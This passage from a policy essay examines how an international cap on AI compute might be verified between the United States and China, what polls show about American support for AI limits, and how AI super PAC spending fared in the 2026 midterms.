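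Some features of AI ease the trade-off, and others worsen it. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, which nobody can count from outside. A compute cap makes AI somewhat more like warships because it limits the use of chips, which are physical objects. Many AI data centres also belong to companies rather than armies, so inspectors there should see fewer military secrets. But civilian and military AI can run on the same chips, and the software may itself be a secret that a government would work hard to protect.

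The amount of monitoring needed also depends on the type of limit. Holding a technically skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few extra weapons change the balance less when the state already has a hundred. By the same reasoning, if one secret system could be decisive, a ban on superintelligence would need closer monitoring than a modest compute cap.

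### Ways to check a limit on AI

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the most detailed survey of the options. It examines how the United States and China could check on each other if either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a violation at least a hundred times harder, for instance by making a banned training run take a hundred times as long.

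Verification would start with finding the chips. Each country would declare its AI data centres and register the chips inside them, and inspectors would visit to check a random sample. Cameras and guarded exits would stop anyone from moving chips between visits. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. A less intrusive method would use chips that respond to signals from servers in different countries. The delay in each response would show roughly where the chip is. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

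Inspectors would then have to learn what the chips were doing. A data centre's operator could log its work and let inspectors repeat some of it in another data centre that both countries trust. If the results matched, the log would be accurate for that part of the work. But the inspectors' equipment would have to handle the operator's code, and Scher and Thiergart write that this code could, in some circumstances, be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons.

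Another approach is to limit the connections between chips. An operator would arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data that many groups would exchange to train one system together. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. This is the closest equivalent to the sensor at the Soviet missile factory.

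A more ambitious option is to seal a small secure processor in a box with each AI chip, where it would report on the chip's work or restrict it. Opening the box would destroy the chip. Inspectors could also interview employees, and governments could protect whistleblowers.

The readiness estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart, while the objections are inferences about what legislators would say.

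| Mechanism | Readiness | Objection it answers | Objection it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspectors' counts | Under 1 year | China won't admit how many chips it has | Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres |
| Joint monitoring of exits | Under 2 years | Chips could leave between visits | The foreign presence would be permanent |
| Remote location checks | 2–4 years | Inspectors would see too much | China might forge the signals |
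| Repeating logged work | No date; needs a data centre that both sides trust | Declared chips could be doing banned training | American code might leak |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Checking the work exposes code | Companies would lose some permitted uses, such as video |
| Secure processor in a sealed box | Under 2 years to design and test, then fitting | Rules would be too rigid, since regulators could update these remotely | A hidden flaw could give China control of American chips |
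| Interviews and whistleblowers | Strong precedent; no date | China could have sites that nobody declared | Americans would speak more freely than Chinese employees |

These estimates date from November 2024 and describe how long development would take, so a mechanism is closer now only if someone has worked on it since. The mechanisms available soonest mostly involve giving foreign inspectors physical access to facilities. Those that reveal less tend to need years of research, and Scher and Thiergart say physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't yet exist. A government that wanted an agreement quickly would therefore have to ask its legislature to accept more intrusion than one that could wait. In the United States, it would also face constitutional limits on what inspectors can demand of private companies.

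Slow links are the main exception, because they need little new technology and protect the code. But they shift the burden onto companies. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility from the 1930s, when governments could have made secret armoured forces easier to spot by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. No government would have accepted such a ban. Slow links would be far less disruptive, but they might limit customers to text by making images or video impractical, and the companies affected would presumably complain to Congress.

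Scher and Thiergart also assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their ratings therefore measure whether engineers and inspectors could do the job if governments let them. Finke gives one reason to think they might. In the 1960s many leaders believed that nuclear war was a serious danger, and he attributes their acceptance of international nuclear inspections to that belief. If he is right, how much intrusion legislators accept will depend on how dangerous they think AI is, and a better-designed inspection will win over few who think the danger is small.

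### Hidden sites and better software

A sceptical senator might object that China could build a secret data centre. Scher and Thiergart largely agree. Satellite images can show large buildings and power supplies, but it is hard to tell from them whether a site is an AI data centre, an ordinary one, or sometimes another kind of industrial building. Satellites may be able to detect sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but Scher and Thiergart don't want an agreement to depend on that. They would therefore track chips from the factory onwards, because a secret data centre is useless without them.

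Their reply is much stronger for future chips than for existing ones. Millions of AI chips were already in use when they wrote, and they knew of no central record of the chips' locations. Sellers' records, intelligence agencies and informants could locate many of them, but missing chips are hard to find because they look like other computer equipment. Scher and Thiergart would add checks on people, because only hundreds to thousands of experts can contribute to the most advanced AI systems or chips. Advanced AI could weaken the method by helping a state make chips in new ways.

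Better software poses a different problem because it reduces the number of chips that a cheat needs, even if inspectors can still count them. If a dangerous system takes 80,000 chips to train today and improved methods halve that number every year, 5,000 would be enough after four years. Satellites might have a fair chance of finding a site with 80,000 chips but would probably miss one with 5,000. Developers are also learning to train a single system across several distant sites, so a cheat might not need even 5,000 chips in one place.

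Scher and Thiergart accept that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. This would keep the limit enforceable for longer, but it would also subject universities and smaller companies to inspection, so more people might ask their senators to vote no. Governments could also lower the cap as software improved, if they could keep agreeing on new figures.

Whether verification is effective depends on how quickly cheating would start to matter, and for AI that could be very soon. Finke assumes that American systems are about seven months ahead of China's. If so, China could erase that lead within a year by violating an agreement and advancing at full speed while the United States held back. By contrast, American officials protested about Russia's missile for about five years before Trump abandoned the INF Treaty.

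## How strongly does the public support limits on AI?

Most Americans want the government to restrain AI companies, but how much restraint they favour depends a good deal on the alternative. The clearest evidence comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports an online-panel survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

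The AI Policy Institute described three policies and asked respondents to choose between two at a time. Under "no regulation", only the users of an AI system would be responsible for illegal activity. "Regulatory guardrails" would require companies to build in safety and security measures, including measures to prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. The third policy was a ban on building anything more powerful than today's systems "for the time being", until research showed that such systems would be safe. The party figures below come from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which includes the full text of the questions.

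| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards over no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Mandatory standards over a temporary ban | 66–21 | 64–26 | 69–18 | 66–19 |
| Temporary ban over no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |

Support for the ban was 63 percent when the alternative was no regulation, but 21 percent when the alternative was standards. If people answered consistently, about two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation would have preferred standards. Similarly, 57 percent chose no local data centre over one with no AI rules, but only 38 percent chose no data centre over one with guardrails.

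In a yes-or-no vote of the kind Putnam described, these voters would choose a ban over no action. But a senator who disliked a treaty could introduce a bill setting domestic standards at the same time, and most voters would apparently prefer the bill, even if it didn't cap how powerful AI systems become.

The institute calls its work independent research, but it wrote the questions itself, and its report reads in places like a case for binding rules. According to the report, most policy questions set each option against its strongest objection. The three questions in the table include no such objection. They mention bioweapons and loss of control but not cost, slower progress or China. Support was somewhat lower where the institute did state an objection. After reading critics' warning that government safety tests could slow American AI development, 59 percent of respondents supported the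 tests and 23 percent opposed them.

Some of the institute's highest figures deserve less weight. For example, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show how to control it. Respondents could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and people tend to agree with survey statements that sound reasonable. In 2023 YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions and got similar answers, which suggests that the institute's panels were sound. But because YouGov used the same wording, the similar answers are little evidence that the questions were sound too.

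### Stop, pause or slow down?

Other pollsters have asked more directly about stopping. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) comes from the Future of Life Institute, which works to steer technology away from extreme risks and so has an interest in finding support for a pause. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked voters about a bill that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had just announced. The progressive news site Common Dreams published the results in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

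Two other polls, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), have sponsors with no obvious stake in the answer, a university and a broadcaster. Some of the Quinnipiac figures used here are from an Arabic-language news report, elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

| Poll | Date | Sample | What respondents considered | Result |
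|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 Sep–5 Oct 2025 | 2,000 adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% in favour |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Sep 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour, 25% against |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 Sep 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether to stop AI or slow it down | Very few would stop it; the general preference was to slow down |
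| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 Sep 2026 | Adults nationwide | Four options for the pace of development | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, same pace 14%, faster 5% |

Far fewer people wanted to stop when "slow down" was one of the answers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77 percent still wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, while 19 percent wanted them to keep the current pace or go faster. That is a large majority for some restraint, although "slow down" could mean anything from a compute cap to a few more weeks of testing.

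The phrase "until proven safe" also makes a pause easier to support, because people can agree to it whether they expect the proof to take six months or never to come. The Future of Life Institute found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should wait for proof of safety or should never exist, a figure that combines both groups. Data for Progress bundled a temporary measure with a permanent one, so its 68 percent doesn't measure support for the ban on superintelligence alone.

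Surveys that did not ask about a particular policy found similar attitudes. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of adults said AI is developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace is about right and 8 percent said it is too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

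### Making people choose

In an ordinary poll, people can ask for safety in one answer and innovation in the next, but a conjoint experiment makes them give something up. Each respondent sees two invented proposals side by side and picks one. Both proposals list the same features, but a computer randomly chooses the version of each feature. After thousands of choices, researchers compare how often people picked proposals with each version of a feature. The other features differ only by chance, so their effects average out. If a feature didn't matter to anyone, people would pick proposals with either version about half the time.

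Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their proposals prioritized either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or companies, and worked at either the national or the international level. Respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, then considered its use in each.

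Across the seven countries, respondents chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. So people weigh safety heavily when they have to choose, but the margin was much narrower than in a May 2026 Fox News poll, in which American voters said by 80 to 19 percent that protecting the public interest should come before promoting innovation.

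Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but that result could be due to chance. Respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules to national ones. In the United States and China, which would matter most to a deal, Americans showed no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg note that public opinion on trade and environmental politics also follows a country's competitive position, which could explain the pattern. Across the full sample, people supported international rules more strongly for military AI than for AI at work or in policing.

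People with high incomes, a university education and professional jobs cared less than others about putting safety first. If legislators resemble them, support for limits may be weaker in Congress than among voters.

### Alone or with other countries?

Americans' support for international cooperation on AI varies widely between polls. In February 2026 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that 77 percent favoured working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs, and 22 percent opposed it. In June the AI Policy Institute found 55 percent in favour of shared safety standards and 26 percent against. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, taken from 15 to 18 May, 51 percent wanted to coordinate with other countries and 49 percent wanted the United States to act independently (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank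 safeguards ahead of innovation*).

Wording could account for most of the difference between these polls. The Maryland question gave no argument against a treaty. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that an agreement might slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". It also let them answer that they weren't sure, as 19 percent did; among the rest, 68 percent were in favour. Fox News offered independence as an attractive alternative instead of asking people to reject cooperation. A campaign over a real treaty would probably resemble the last two questions more than the first, since opponents would certainly bring up China and would present going it alone as strength.

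The Maryland researchers have also surveyed the public about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control, with an international agency to enforce the ban. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the survey of 1,202 adults, conducted from 30 July to 7 August 2025. Respondents read a briefing and then arguments for and against, which experts from each side had reviewed.

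Between 60 and 64 percent of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, among them the warning that enemies could gain the upper hand by using weapons that the United States had given up. Between 74 and 81 percent found the supporting arguments convincing. After hearing both sides, 74 percent favoured the treaty, a binding international ban, including 75 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats. Support had been 81 percent in March 2024, and the fall is probably more than chance. Even so, few other results suggest so strongly that support for a treaty can survive a debate.

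The decline may not have continued. The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of 2,509 adults from 11 to 26 February 2026, found that 79 percent favoured a treaty on these weapons. About four-fifths of the sample answered each question. The treaty question was shorter and included no arguments or enforcement agency, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. A ban on one kind of weapon is also easier to picture than a limit on general-purpose systems, and it wouldn't affect the AI products people use at work.

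*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of which institutions Americans would trust with AI, conducted with 2,000 adults from the research organisation RAND's panel in March and April 2025. Seventy-two percent rated the importance of the United States leading the world in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China leading at 6 or more. Yet when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI, more than half of those who named an option chose a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People who were more concerned about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

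This is weaker support for international oversight than it appears. The most common answer was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues read as having no opinion, but it could equally express distrust of everyone on the list. The question was also about who should run the systems, not who should check that countries are keeping to a limit. Some respondents might have taken "multinational partnership" to mean one with Britain and Japan, and others one with China.

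Two small experiments tried to increase Americans' support for cooperation. In the first, 39 people considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI, and most concluded that they would trust nobody. In the second, 40 people imagined being president and deciding whether to attack China after a breakthrough in AI. Neither exercise measurably changed attitudes to cooperation. The experiments were too small to detect anything but a large effect, and there was little room for one because people already rated a joint international project about 6 out of 7 on average when the alternative was a race. In the second experiment, 90 percent of conservatives and 20 percent of liberals authorised the attack, but the two groups held similar views about cooperation.

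### The argument that China will not stop

Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage, and polls show that many Americans share part of this concern. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important.

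Much of the apparent disagreement between surveys about competition with China comes from whether pollsters count "somewhat important" answers. The Associated Press and NORC found that slightly fewer than half of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to consider this competition. Quinnipiac found that 69 percent thought it important to keep competing, and Pew's figure is 77 percent if "somewhat" answers are included. In the Associated Press and NORC results, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, well above the share who said the same about competition.

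In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports that the survey worded the argument for building superintelligent AI before China does in five ways, and majorities rejected it each time. But in the institute's June 2026 survey, 71 percent cared more about keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving its strategic advantage than about giving developers freedom to innovate. Voters who reject a race to superintelligence may therefore still oppose anything that seems to help China.

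Americans also disagree with many experts about which country is ahead in AI. Pew found that 36 percent of Americans think China is more advanced, 12 percent think the United States is, 18 percent think the two are level, and a third aren't sure. A cap that froze current capabilities would therefore look to many voters like locking in China's lead, even if American systems were several months ahead. The Arctic experiment with Russian bases suggests they would resent that. But people who think China is ahead might welcome an agreement that stopped it from extending its lead.

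CBS News found that Americans want to slow AI down and that most also think the United States must develop it faster than China. Both can happen only if China slows down too. An agreement that bound both countries and let each check on the other would come closer to what these people want than a race or an American pause. It would satisfy them fully only if it left the United States ahead.

### Party, knowledge and cost

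Democratic and Republican voters are close together on safety rules but further apart on the pace of development and foreign policy. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, they were five points apart on preferring standards to no regulation, but 17 points apart on preferring a temporary ban to no regulation. About three-quarters of Democrats told the Associated Press and NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll covered in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI will cause human extinction, including 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans.

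Fox News found that six in ten Democrats favoured coordinating with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting independently. But the AI Policy Institute found that more Republicans supported shared standards than opposed them, 49 percent to 33. Republican senators could cite the first poll to oppose coordination or the second to support it. The results for independents are even less consistent. They were the group least favourable to a treaty in the Maryland survey and most favourable to shared standards in the AI Policy Institute's. The Los Angeles Times reports that few people think either party handles AI better, so there may still be time for non-partisan experts like those in Guisinger and Saunders's study to influence opinion.

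Many poll respondents know little about the details. On 18 and 19 June 2026 the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults, and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky AI system. But in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with a dispute between the government and Anthropic, a leading AI company, to say whom they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe. People can believe quite firmly that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous system and still have almost no opinion about a particular inspection plan. They would have to form one during the ratification fight, while both sides tried to influence them.

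Pollsters have mostly described the downsides of limiting AI in vague terms. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9 percent oppose them, but people who already think AI is going too fast may not see a slowdown as a drawback. The Maryland researchers tested support harder in 2025 by presenting arguments against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people, including that regulation would harm innovation. The arguments convinced between 59 and 69 percent of respondents, yet 79 percent still ended up supporting a required government test, about the same as in 2024. None of these pollsters asked respondents to accept a specific personal loss, such as a delayed medical treatment or a smaller retirement account. CBS News found that Americans expect AI to help with medical discoveries, so opponents of a limit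 could appeal to that expectation.

Support for some government restraint looks firm. It appears in polls sponsored by universities, companies and advocacy groups, in both parties, and after respondents have heard opposing arguments. Support for a pause or a ban is softer, because it shrinks when respondents can choose standards or a slowdown instead. Support for international limits depends most on wording, which can shift Republicans from net support to net opposition. Even firm support might not affect many votes, and exit polls can measure that effect better than policy surveys can.

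### What pollsters have not asked

None of the reported questions in these surveys describes a verifiable limit on frontier AI. The treaty questions leave out what a treaty would require, and the pause questions don't specify whether China would pause too. Nobody has asked Americans whether they would accept a cap on training compute if inspectors could confirm that China was observing the same cap, or whether they would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres in return. Nobody has asked them how much undetected cheating they would tolerate either, although a senator's vote may depend on that.

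A conjoint experiment would suit these questions. Researchers could vary whether China accepts the limit, how likely inspectors are to catch cheating in time, whether foreigners enter American sites, how large a lead the United States keeps and how much the limit costs an ordinary household. They could also vary the president's reputation and whether generals endorse the limit. The results would show, for instance, whether a better chance of catching China cheating gains more support than admitting Chinese inspectors loses.

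The same experiment would be worth running in China. Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, but no proposal they saw specified that American companies would face the same restrictions or that Chinese inspectors could check on site.

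## Do public concern and campaign money change what legislators do?

The public can change a legislature's decisions by persuading its members or replacing them. The nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s tried both. It is the closest precedent for a popular campaign to limit AI, because its supporters wanted a rival to accept the same limit and each side to be able to verify the other's compliance.

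Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, began the nuclear freeze campaign in 1980 by proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In polls, roughly 70 percent of Americans supported a freeze. On 12 June 1982, between 750,000 and a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York, and that year voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that voted on them.

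The House of Representatives rejected a nuclear freeze resolution in August 1982 by 204 votes to 202. Democrats gained 26 seats in the November midterms, and in May 1983 the House passed a resolution by 278 to 149. It only urged the president to negotiate, and an amendment would cancel the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. Later that month the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. At least 82 of the House's 435 members must therefore have voted for both the freeze and the missile. The Senate set a freeze proposal aside that October by 58 to 40, and the United States and the Soviet Union never adopted a freeze. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze, lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it.

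Historians disagree about whether the movement nonetheless pushed Reagan to negotiate. Lawrence Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that it did. In April 1982, as the campaign spread, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The next month he proposed large cuts in long-range missiles. But Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) traces Reagan's wish to eliminate nuclear weapons to long before the freeze campaign. In November 1981, before the freeze had reached a vote in Congress, Reagan had also offered to give up intermediate-range missiles if the Soviets did, though protests in Western Europe were already large. He signed the INF Treaty only after Gorbachev came to power and the American movement shrank.

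The timing suggests that the movement made Reagan more willing to negotiate but had little influence on what he eventually signed. Congress did use some of the pressure to win concessions. In 1983 several moderate Democrats, including Les Aspin and Al Gore, supported the MX missile after Reagan promised more flexibility in the talks on long-range weapons. Members of Congress who faced a popular campaign to limit AI could similarly vote for a resolution urging talks with China and then vote to fund more powerful systems.

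### Telling legislators what voters think

It is hard to tell from votes alone whether legislators follow public opinion, because they may already share their constituents' views. Butler and Nickerson (2011) addressed this problem with an experiment in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* They surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a 2008 special session, then sent half the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

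The result suggests that some legislators go against public opinion because they don't know what it is. National polls on AI may therefore influence a senator less than a good poll of the senator's own state. But legislators don't always want the information. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021), Kalla and Porter offered 2,346 American legislators data on their constituents' views. Only 11 percent looked at it, and those who did were no better at estimating what their constituents thought.

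In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) presented members of the Israeli parliament with an imaginary crisis and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when told the public favoured it, and expected serious consequences for defying the public. In separate experiments on voters in Israel and the United States, security policy affected people's choice of party or candidate as much as economic policy did.

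Voters can therefore influence security policy by pressing current politicians and by electing different ones. However, a military crisis gets far more attention than an arms treaty, so Bower's argument that senators can safely vote against a popular treaty may still hold if voters never hear about the vote. The 2026 midterms were the first national elections in which AI itself got that kind of attention.

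### How much did the AI groups spend?

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* The other, Public First, wants stricter safeguards. The AI company Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm in 2026, but Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the donation on elections.

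News reports give very different totals for the two sides, with the largest in NDTV Profit. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a tracker run by the writer Molly White, and *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, draws on reporting by Politico.

| Report | What the figure covers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Public First, by its own count | Over $63 million |
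| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future | At least $54 million |
| Stan | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| ynet | Groups for regulation; groups for the industry | $44.4 million; $27.9 million |
| Sledge | Both networks, primaries only, from federal records | $50.7 million |

The first two figures total at least $117 million, far more than the $79 million or the $72.3 million that ynet's figures add up to. Part of the gap is spending outside congressional races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race, which a count of House and Senate seats would leave out. The networks' own totals may also include general advertising and running costs. Sledge's figure covers only the period before the general election, so it is compatible with either of the lower totals. Every report that gives separate figures for the two sides shows that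 supporters of regulation spent more.

Neither network was the biggest spender of the election. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million.

### The races

More than two-fifths of the networks' spending in the primaries was for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. The act requires frontier AI developers to publish their safety protocols and disclose breaches. Bores ran for Congress in a safe Democratic district in Manhattan, so the June primary would effectively decide the seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. ynet gives a higher one of $27 million, probably because it includes other groups that favoured regulation.

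Bores lost, even though his supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's money may have changed who holds the seat but not how that person votes on AI. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*, published eight months before the primary, reported that Lasher had another advantage as a protégé of the retiring congressman. It also predicted that the industry would use such races to warn other legislators against supporting AI safety laws.

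Leading the Future lost funding over the warning. After the primary, many OpenAI employees objected to the group's role, and Brockman abandoned a planned donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Some legislators may still have decided to avoid the subject, but there is no record of bills that were never introduced.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a new super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million in the general election supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. NDTV Profit puts the figure at just over $4.1 million; the money came through two campaign arms, so a count could easily miss some of it. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. The money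 didn't save Graham, but her defeat doesn't show that the money, or AI, cost her the seat. The super PAC joined the race only in its final weeks, when she was already in trouble, and Democrats also won Senate seats that year in Texas and Kansas.

Two legislators who helped write state AI laws did win House seats with Public First's help. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law on frontier AI, ran in another safe Democratic district, San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, made his AI record central to his campaign and won a swing district that a Republican had narrowly won in 2024. Their victories are good evidence that writing an AI law doesn't have to end a political career, although a strong year for Democrats helped Rutinel.

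### What the money bought

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and NDTV Profit reports that 41 of them won, with two races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the group put much of its money into safe seats. A group that backed 38 candidates who each had a 98 percent chance of winning and 10 who each had an even chance could expect about 42 wins even if its support made no difference.

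Public First had harder races, so its lower success rate doesn't show that its money did less. Stan cites a tally of the closest contests, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost, as one would expect if national politics mattered more than AI money. According to Sledge, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general-election races, which leaves few cases for testing the money's effect.

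Candidates who took the money did not always adopt their donors' views. Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican whom Leading the Future helped, endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, stressed American innovation and competitiveness after receiving nearly $600,000 in support, but he may have received it because he already held those views.

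Donations may get donors access to legislators and their staff even when they don't change votes. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman describe an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local people who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some offices, chosen at random, that these people were donors. Senior officials in those offices were three to four times as likely to make themselves available. Access probably helps opponents of a limit more than its supporters, because a limit must pass every stage and opponents need to stop it at only one.

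Politicians who support AI regulation do not necessarily want limits on AI development. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, won her primary with more than $1.6 million from a Public First super PAC and promised transparency, accountability and technical standards. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom the Public First network also supported, has proposed evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. None of these measures requires a cap on computing power. According to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, the newly elected politicians who favour a pause tend to come from the Democrats' progressive wing, and Foushee beat a progressive challenger.

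### What the exit polls measured

An NBC News exit poll found that 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. CBS News also reported a figure of over half for data centres, but this is hardly independent confirmation. The research firm SSRS conducts one voter survey for the Associated Press, NBC, CBS and four other broadcasters, according to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*.

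*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that only 23 percent of voters called AI a crucial issue, while another 33 percent called it major. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that more than half called government corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said the same of the cost of living. Voters could call as many issues crucial or major as they liked, so several other issues could matter more to them even though 56 percent gave AI one of those ratings. The Center for AI Safety finds that more people cited corruption, living costs, the Iran war and immigration enforcement, which would put AI about fifth.

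When voters had to name one top issue, 39 percent chose the economy, 32 percent democracy and 14 percent immigration, according to early figures in Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). Health care, foreign policy and crime made up the rest, so AI was probably not on the list. About four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Voters blamed him for high prices and thought his tariffs and the war had made them worse.

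Some voters may not have separated these issues from AI. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reports that Blue Rose, a Democratic polling firm, found that people saw the cost of living and the rise of AI as a single threat from a system rigged for the elite. A voter angry about an electricity bill could reasonably blame both inflation and a nearby data centre, but cheaper electricity might satisfy that voter without any limit on AI.

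Neither of NBC's figures therefore shows a mandate for limits. The 56 percent measures how much an issue mattered to voters, not what they wanted done about it. People who expect more harm than good may be thinking of lost jobs, chatbots that harm children or a catastrophe, and might want quite different laws depending on which harm they have in mind. Voters also had to weigh candidates' positions on other issues, and very few candidates were offering a limit that would also apply to China.

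### Voting against data centres

Voters had much clearer opinions about data centres. Seventy-six percent told NBC they would oppose a new one in their community. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reported that 41 local measures to restrict them were on election-day ballots in ten states, and that the industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The Center for AI Safety later counted 45 measures, of which the industry lost 44. Trackers differ on which measures to include, and some results came in late.

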